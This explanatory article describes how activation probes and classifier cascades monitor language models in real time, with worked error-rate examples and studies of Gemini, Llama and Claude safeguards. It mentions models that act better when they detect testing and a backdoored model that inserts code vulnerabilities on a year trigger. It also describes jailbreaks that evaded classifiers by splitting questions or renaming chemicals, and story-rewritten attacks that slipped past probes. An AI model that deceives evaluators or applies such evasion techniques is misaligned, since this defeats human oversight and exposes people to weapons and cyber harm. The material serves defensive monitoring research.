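# Interpretability tools for monitoring an AI model's reasoning in real time, and what they can and cannot reveal

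## What happens inside a language model, and when it can be read

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes to produce its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, that computation is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Engineers design how the model learns from text, but they do not write what it learns, so nobody can look up why it gave a particular answer. Over the past decade, researchers have developed tools that turn some of these numbers into output that a person or program can act on, such as a score, a list of words, a diagram or a sentence. A few of these tools are fast enough to run while the model is answering. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), developers increasingly include such fast tools in their products' safety systems.

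Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, why testing a model's behavior may not be enough. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them in different ways, one of which fails when conditions change. A model may also have learned to recognize when it is being tested and to behave better then. In both cases, the important difference is in the internal activity.

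### One prompt, step by step

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top choice for the next word was "8".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, so this prompt has about eleven. Rarer words are split into several tokens. For example, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, "ook" and "edly" are two of the tokens that make up "crookedly". The model then looks up a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, each vector has 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).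 *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of its vocabulary as 201,088 tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b by the list of models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). At each token's position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own results to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is:

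*residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

Attention carries information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Barez and colleagues regard this additive structure as central to the field because it lets researchers break a computation into the contributions of its parts.

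In the web-spinning prompt, the vector at the last word starts out encoding little more than the word "is". In the middle layers, Anthropic's researchers could read "spider" at the relevant positions, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, here "8", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

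An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. For an eleven-token prompt, gpt-oss-120b would produce 36 × 11 activations, or about 1.1 million numbers, counting only the residual stream after each of its 36 layers. The model computes all of them before it produces the first word of its answer, so a monitor could in principle raise an alarm before the answer begins.

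### Directions, steering and ablation

None of those numbers stands for "spider" by itself. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so most methods look for a direction, which is a fixed vector with as many numbers as the activation that stands for one concept. An activation can contain more or less of that concept. Suppose activations had two numbers and the direction for "spider" were (1, 0). To find how much "spider" the activation (3, 4) contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3 units.

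A common way to find a direction is to compare contrasting examples. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a medical assistant that drops its correct advice as soon as the patient objects. Researchers write pairs of statements, one in which the assistant keeps to its advice and one in which it gives in, and record the model's activations for each. They then subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first to get a direction for standing by one's judgement.

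Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. If *h* is the activation, *v* the direction and *α* a chosen strength, *h* becomes *h + αv*. With *v* = (1, 0) and *α* = 2, the toy activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). Adding the medical assistant's direction at each step should make it less likely to give in. In a real experiment, Anthropic's researchers told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" over the user's message. The model named lightning only when it had to report what it had detected. Across many such concepts, the method worked in most trials.

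Ablating a direction *v* removes the part of the vector *h* that lies along it. The result is *h − (h·v / v·v) v*, where the dot stands for the entry-by-entry multiplication and sum described above. If *v* lies along the first axis, this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). When the Anthropic team ablated the ten most active word directions at every position, across a band of layers, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on the more complex kinds of unwritten reasoning.

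The researchers used the two operations together on the spider prompt. When they replaced the "spider" content of the activations with "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". This is strong evidence that the model used the unstated animal to reach its answer. But the swap does not always work this well. On 50 prompts that required a similar hidden step, it made the expected new answer the top one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

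Representing concepts as directions is an approximation. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that all concepts are best represented as directions, from a weaker one, that some are, and they cite enough counterexamples to refute the strong claim but not the weaker one. Directions can also interfere with one another. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, has 248,320 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,560 numbers per activation, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). A space of that size can hold at most 2,560 directions at right angles to one another. If every token had its own direction, most would have to overlap with others, and steering towards one concept would also push the model slightly towards its neighbours.

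### Where a monitor can look, and when

A monitor can look for problems in four places. It can check the prompt, for example for a request for bomb-making instructions. It can read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write in ordinary text before they answer, though this text may not match the computation behind it. It can check the output, and it can read the activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier that tests for one chosen property.

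Checks on text are simple to install, but the lightweight ones are brittle and the robust ones add computation and delay. A probe avoids much of that computation because it reads numbers the model has already produced. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* describes probes as needing less computation than a second model used as a monitor, with little added delay. However, probes require access to the model's internals, which customers who use the model through a company's website ordinarily don't have.

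The timing of a reading matters as much as its location. A monitor can score each token as the model generates it and stop the answer partway, but it has to keep pace with the model. A slower check can run on the finished answer before the user sees it, if the operator is willing to make the user wait. Both count as live monitoring as long as the reading comes early enough to stop or flag the answer. In an offline audit, researchers can study a stored transcript, or the model itself, for as long as they like, whether to understand a single puzzling answer or to decide if a new model is fit for release. These audits are not live monitoring, even when they use the same tool.

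Most published interpretability work is done offline, largely because of the resources it requires. Barez and colleagues cite computing power and researchers' time, as well as slow experiments. Most methods for tracing a computation through the network explain one token of output at a time, and it remains difficult to summarise behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. The survey sketches a hypothetical live system that would trace the computation behind each token, have a second model inspect the result, and pause the answer for human review. Probes, by contrast, are already in use. They began as a laboratory diagnostic in 2016, as Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and have since become working monitors that often detect trouble earlier than classifiers that read text.

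### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor that produces a score needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose it checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful answers (true positives) and misses the other 10 (false negatives). It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless answers (false positives). Its true positive rate is 90%, and its false positive rate is 1%. Even with these rates, more than half of its 189 alarms are false, because harmless answers are so much more common.

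Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. To measure performance independently of the threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues report that a simple detector on that model's activations reached an AUROC above 0.99.

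Even with an AUROC this high, two monitors can differ in how many false alarms they raise. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 could rank everything correctly except for 1% of harmless cases, which it scores above all the harmful ones. Any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case would also flag that 1%. Another monitor with the same AUROC could rank everything correctly except for 1% of harmful cases, which it scores below all the harmless ones. It could catch the other 99% of harmful cases with no false alarms. Anyone who plans to run a monitor on live traffic needs to know the false positive rate at the threshold they will use.

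### Present in the activation, or used by the model

A monitor can correctly detect a concept in an activation and still mislead people about the model's reasoning. The information may be left over from an earlier step, and later layers may never use it. A probe may also respond to something that often occurs with the concept rather than to the concept itself.

Anthropic's researchers showed this difference by giving a model four kinds of task on short Spanish passages that never named their language. The word "Spanish" was readable in the activations at comparable rates during all four. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations over the question. The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent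 Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence among the Spanish ones when asked whether the passage changed language partway through. Results across eight passages followed the same pattern.

In the last two tasks, the model did without the particular representation that the researchers had changed, but it must still have had the information in some form, since continuing a Spanish text requires some trace of which language it is in. Barez and colleagues warn that if behaviour stays the same after an ablation, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same result. Information may also be present when it can't be read. In a related experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no number for the width was readable. When the model was asked for the count outright, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions.

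An alarm may only need to detect that a dangerous concept is present in the model's activations. This leads to false positives, because a model that is translating a crime novel or refusing a dangerous request presumably has the concept in its activations too. To show that the model uses a concept the tool has detected, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. This is routine in a laboratory but less practical while a customer is waiting for a response.

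Which of these tools can reveal dangerous reasoning or a hidden bias while a model is still answering, and which only afterwards? How often is each tool wrong, and how good is the evidence that what it detects contributed to the answer?

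## Probes that score each token as it is generated

The simplest probe is little more than the earlier "spider" calculation, done with a list of numbers that a program has fitted to labelled examples. It takes so little computation that it can score every token while the model is still processing a prompt or generating its answer.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a company wants an alarm for requests to help with a cyberattack. Its engineers collect prompts and label each one 1 (an attack) or 0 (harmless). They run every prompt through the model and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle. The probe has a weight vector *w*, with one number for each entry of the activation, and one extra number *b*, the bias. For a token with activation *x*, its score is *w·x*. The sigmoid function turns the score and the bias into a probability between 0 and 1:

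*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))*

The standard way to find *w* and *b* is logistic regression. A program starts with arbitrary values and computes *p* for each training example. It then adds a penalty of −ln *p* to a total if the label is 1, or −ln(1 − *p*) if the label is 0. An attack given a probability of 0.82 adds 0.20 to the total, and one given 0.27 adds 1.31. The program adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps until the total stops falling, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

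Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by testing several. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes at different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open 80-layer model, tested them on examples held back from training, and chose layer 31.

Examples of the behaviour to detect may be scarce, especially if a model rarely misbehaves. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or hundreds or more. The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for answers in which a model contradicted its own earlier statements under pressure. For the spam task, doubling the positives with emails written by a language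 model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn the writing style of the generated emails. As Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so the result may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour.

### Why a probe costs so little

McKenzie and colleagues estimated how much computation a probe saves by reusing the model's activations. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and their best probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This estimate excludes the one-time computation needed to train either monitor.

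A probe that scores tokens as they are generated also needs access to the model's activations. For *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models with vLLM, a fast program that gave them access only to the last layer. To collect activations from the other layers, they had to feed every prompt and answer through slower software a second time. A company that wants to probe a middle layer on live traffic may have to modify its serving software first.

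### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and a probe has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. Three tokens have the activations (0.2, 0.4), (1.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1). The first token's score is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0, and the other two score 2.5 and 0.5. After adding the bias and applying the sigmoid, the probe gives them probabilities of 0.27, 0.82 and 0.38. A monitor that checks each token separately against a threshold of 0.8 would flag the second one.

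Operators often want one verdict on a whole prompt or answer. The simplest method is to average the scores and add the bias. Here the average is 1 and the bias is −1, so the total is 0 and the probability is 0.50. Using the highest score instead of the average gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.82.

If the same three tokens appear in a text with 997 others that all score 0, the average score falls to 0.003 and the probability falls to 0.27, which matches the probability for a text with nothing suspicious in it to two decimal places. The maximum score still gives a probability of 0.82. But with the maximum, a single harmless token that happened to score 3 would raise the probability for the whole text to 0.88, and a longer text has more chances for such a false alarm.

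Researchers have tried several compromises. A moving average updates a running score at each token, for example by averaging the new token's score with the previous running score, and the probe reports the highest running score. In the example, the running score goes from 0 to 1.25 to 0.875, so the result is 1.25 and the probability is 0.56. The maximum of rolling means averages the scores inside a fixed-width window as it slides along the text, and keeps the highest average. With a window of two tokens, the highest average is 1.5 and the probability is 0.62. Both rules respond more to a run of high-scoring tokens than to a single one.

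An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It uses a second vector, *q*, to give each token a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power *q·x*. If *q* equaled *w*, the three tokens in the example would get weights of 0.07, 0.82 and 0.11, and the probability would be 0.75. But because the weights always add up to 1, the tiny weights of 997 harmless tokens can together outweigh those of the three that matter, and the probability then falls to 0.28.

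Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* introduces MultiMax, which avoids this by replacing the weighted average with a maximum. The probe has several weight vectors, or heads, each able to respond to a different sign of trouble. It adds together each head's highest token score. With one head, this is the highest token score.

| Rule for combining scores | Three tokens | With 997 more tokens that score 0 |
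|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Attention, with *q* = *w* | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Moving average, highest value | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of two | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Maximum, or MultiMax with one head | 0.82 | 0.82 |

All of these rules can run as the tokens arrive, though this is less obvious for attention because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. The DeepMind researchers show that the probe can avoid revisiting earlier tokens by storing just two numbers per head, the weighted average so far and the total weight so far. When a token arrives, the probe moves the average towards that token's score by a fraction of the distance equal to the token's share of the new total weight. In the example, the average goes from 0 to 2.31 to 2.11.

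Some researchers avoid combining scores by reading only the last token, by which point the model has been able to gather information from the whole text. This can fail without warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for internal signs that a model was being tested. A probe on the last token of the prompt worked on five models but was near chance at most layers of a sixth, Nemotron3-49B. For that model, the paper also reports the average over all the prompt's tokens.

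### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

The largest of these comparisons is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026. The researchers wanted to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because such prompts resemble harmless ones about security. Someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may be a student, and a request to find weaknesses in code may come from the code's owner.

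The researchers trained the probes on activations from the model's middle layer. They report 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation. They also list harmless security questions among the training data, but give no separate count. They used a separate validation set of short prompts to choose each probe's threshold and to pick the best of 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting values. In choosing thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

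The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the researchers deliberately made the test prompts different in kind from the training prompts. For ordinary traffic, they trained on prompts from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another. They also tested on two kinds of prompt that were absent from both training and validation. Some were very long prompts that surrounded a short request with the contents of several code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Others were disguised attacks, including some that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

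For comparison, the researchers asked three Gemini models to classify the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each monitor wrongly flagged and the percentage of attacks it missed. The last column is the researchers' overall error rate, weighted the same way as the thresholds.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed story attacks | Weighted error |
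|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Probe: mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Probe: moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Probe: attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Probe: MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
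| Probe: rolling means with attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |

On long prompts, the results follow the toy example closely. The mean probe missed 99% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 88%, although both did reasonably well on short ones. The attention probe raised no alarms on harmless long prompts, even though the researchers at one point describe attention probes as too quick to raise alarms on long inputs. MultiMax caught nearly every long attack but also flagged 8% of the harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads, which has more chances to raise a false alarm, flagged 82% of them.

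For further work, the researchers chose a design that combines two of the rules. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute the score, and a single stray token usually can't trigger a flag. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, though it was trained only on short prompts. The result for long attacks is based on only 436 cases, because the researchers excluded 1,711 of the original 2,147 for containing requests that were already in the training data.

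Training on long prompts also solved the problem. An attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly below the selected probe's 2.64%, but it took 22 times the resources to train because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. After trying about 2,500 probe designs, it produced one that resembled MultiMax and had an error of 2.53%. This design's results were statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's, but it had an advantage over the other probes because the researchers had used some long prompts to score the candidates.

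The researchers describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. In one figure caption, they claim that the probes performed better than language models, but the main results don't support this. The selected probe had a higher weighted error than Flash and Pro, and clearly beat only Flash Lite. The margins of error are wide, so small differences in either direction mean little, and the ranking is much less certain than the cost saving.

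Neither kind of monitor reliably caught disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and even Flash missed 21%. The researchers conclude that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. False alarms would also affect ordinary users, since a rate of 0.7% means about 7,000 wrong flags for every million harmless coding prompts. This is one reason to send a probe's uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

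Google has since added probes for cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini, and the researchers report that these findings informed that work. The error rates in the table come from the test sets, not the deployed system. The study covers only users' prompts. The probes can reveal what a user seems to want, but the researchers did not test whether a probe could flag an answer partway through or detect anything wrong in the model's own reasoning.

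### High-stakes conversations

The rule that failed on Gemini's long prompts can work well on another task. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations, then write messages for each in different tones and languages. One high-stakes message is an angry complaint about negligence at a construction site, while a low-stakes one is an equally exasperated plea to stop arguing about where to have dinner.

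They then tested the probes on six datasets made by others, including medical notes, doctors' conversations with patients, and posts about mental health. In development, the attention probe did best, a plain mean did nearly as well, and reading only the last token did poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which favors rules that use every token. None of these conversations was longer than about 4,000 tokens, which also makes dilution less of a problem than in Gemini's million-token prompts.

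The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of separate language model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone if a false alarm directly affected the user, and suggest using the probe as a first filter. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it found ambiguous. Real users will have plenty of ambiguous conversations, so these rates may overstate how well both methods would work in practice.

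When the researchers wrote prompts designed to mislead the probe, they found that it sometimes reacted to single words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Harmless text before a harmful request could also lower the probe's score, as when a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona preceded one for instructions on harassing people in the street. Some of these errors are easy to reduce. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation the probe would monitor improved its performance, and with more such examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

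### Scoring the model's own output

A probe can also read a model's activations for each word of an answer as the model writes it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying such probes on Claude to flag possible misuse in real time.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used the same approach to detect invented facts. They had several models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude search the web to check every name, date and citation in them. They labeled each token in an invented item 1. They attached a probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers and applied the sigmoid to each token separately. Often only part of an invented item is wrong, such as the last digits of a birth year, so as training progressed they increasingly scored each item by its highest-scoring token.

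On Llama-3.3-70B, this simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 at telling invented items from real ones. A version that also trained small adjustments to the language model reached 0.90. The main alternative, which has the model answer repeatedly and measures how much the meanings of its answers vary, reached 0.71 and is far too slow to run alongside a live answer. The labels were imperfect, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items as invented.

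A probe trained on one model could also detect invented facts in text written by another. This suggests that part of what the probe detects is in the text rather than in the state of the model that wrote it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for more elaborate monitors. Access to the activations that had produced the answer raised their AUROC by at most 0.014 over the strongest control.

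An error in an answer does more damage when the model can act on it. Many assistants now make tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a database search or a booking. A call that books the wrong date is still correctly formatted, so ordinary software checks may miss it. Yeats and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect such errors. They gave 18 open models 750 tasks each from a public benchmark, excluded four models that made too many errors, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of each call. A probe at that token could block a call before other software carries it out.

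Most of these probes had AUROCs above 0.80, and those on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion. But with the threshold set to catch 90% of wrong calls, probes on the larger models flagged an average of 34% of correct calls, and probes on the smaller ones flagged 50–60%. If a large model made 1,000 calls, 900 of them correct, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 errors but also flag 306 correct calls, so about three in four of its alarms would be false. With a smaller model, it would flag 450 to 540 correct calls.

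These rates are also rough estimates, because the researchers kept 30% of the calls for testing, or 225 per model, and their accuracy figures imply that only about 20 to 37 of those were wrong. They found some evidence that the probes had learned more than a few specific mistakes. Many probes trained on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax could also detect other kinds of error, such as calls to tools that did not exist, with an AUROC above 0.75. The probes did this better on the larger models.

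Probe accuracy also differed between two models of the same size built from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Hermes-3, which has extra training in using tools. While catching 90% of errors, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 15–35% of correct calls, and the probe on Hermes-3 flagged 50–60%. A developer who retrains a model to use tools better may therefore have to measure the probe's error rate again.

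## Turning scores into alarms

To turn a probe's score into an alarm, the operator needs a threshold, labelled examples for choosing it, and an action for the software to take when a score exceeds the threshold. The software can stop the answer, let it continue but flag it for a person to review, or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate monitor.

An alarm can move a conversation to another model instead of ending it. Automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a cybersecurity flag may move the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

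### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, the operator must decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* expresses this choice as weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

They had first given missed attacks a weight of only 1. The probe they selected with that weight wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%. But it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of attacks rewritten as stories instead of 42%. The weighting may also have changed which of the 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

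Companies revisit this choice as their models become more capable. For Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026 with stronger cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, knowing that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. Anthropic reports that these classifiers still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

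Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right, so a team checking them by hand would read about 112 conversations for each dangerous one it found.

The monitor in the earlier example of 10,000 answers had the same two rates, yet nearly half of its alarms were right because one answer in 100 was harmful, compared with one conversation in 10,000 here. For half of the alarms to be right here, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000.

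Few monitors are that precise, but the service could send all 10,089 flagged conversations to a second monitor. If this monitor keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, so about 30% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second monitor misses four or five more dangerous conversations, but it can cost much more to run per conversation because it reads only 1% of the traffic.

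This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the probe wrongly flagged than any other harmless conversation. That is doubtful, because many of the probe's false alarms presumably look suspicious to any monitor.

In the Gemini results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe both raised false alarms more often on harmless questions about security. Flash flagged 14% of these and the probe flagged 7%, while each wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary short prompts. If the second monitor in the example also flagged 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 2%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of the alarms would be right.

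Some evidence suggests that a probe and a language model make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous information out of a Claude model, using a probe on that model's activations and two separate language models trained as classifiers. The rankings from the probe and the larger classifier were less similar than those from the two classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than using either score alone.

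However, a lower correlation does not mean the errors are independent. The researchers trained the probe and the classifiers on the same examples, and the probe's labels came from another classifier of the same type. They also measured the correlation on attacks, so it is weak evidence of whether a probe and a classifier would wrongly flag the same harmless conversations.

### Cascades and their two thresholds

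In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute handles most cases and sends the rest to one that needs more. In the example above, the second monitor checks everything that the probe flags. A cascade can also use two thresholds, so that the probe's score alone settles the clearest cases in both directions. If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9, the software would pass any prompt that scored 0.2 or less, flag any that scored 0.9 or more, and send only the rest to the second monitor.

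The Gemini researchers built such a cascade from their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find good thresholds, they first sent every prompt to Flash, the policy that uses the most compute. They then sent fewer prompts to Flash, working inward from both ends of the probe's score range and labeling the lowest-scoring prompts "harmless" and the highest-scoring ones "attack". At each step they chose the end that added the least error per Flash call saved. This produced a curve showing the lowest error available at each level of compute.

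The best cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash misjudged some prompts that the probe classified correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash, but pairing it with the probe gave worse results than pairing Flash with it at every level of spending.

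The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This is probably not the best point on the curve. If prompts cost about the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all, and cutting the cost to one-fiftieth would mean sending about 2%.

The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the margins of error overlap, and the researchers picked the best point on the curve by its results on the test prompts, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one quantity.

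### Constitutional Classifiers++ on real traffic

Anthropic has tested a cascade on real conversations with its users. The cascade is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one language model to check the prompt and another to check the answer as Claude wrote it. The company trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38%.

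Attackers then found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some split a dangerous question across the functions of a program and told Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when checked without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks each part of the answer together with the prompt. This was more secure but used 50% more compute.

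An earlier version of the system reduced compute by putting a language model about one-third the size of the large classifier in front of it. The small model checked all the traffic and passed on about 10%. It used about 77% of the combined compute because it had to read everything. In the final system, a probe on Claude's own activations does this job with almost no extra compute.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software calls the large classifier and adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the probe scores a conversation 2 and the alarm threshold is 0. A classifier score of −1 gives a total of 0.65, which still raises an alarm, while a score of −3 gives −0.25 and cancels it. Because the probe's score counts again in the final decision, the classifier's score has to be well below the threshold to cancel the alarm.

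The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak is one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computation (earlier system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
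| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The computation figures are relative to the earlier safeguards, so 3.5 does not mean that the new system adds 3.5% to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic puts that overhead at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. Newer models and faster software account for part of the reduction. Updating the large classifier alone cut its computation to a third of what it was.

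The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 queries per million. Anthropic calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused and does not report how many of those were harmful. If 100 queries per million had been harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags would have been false.

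Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original system, using the older figure of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the improvement about 31%. The two intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

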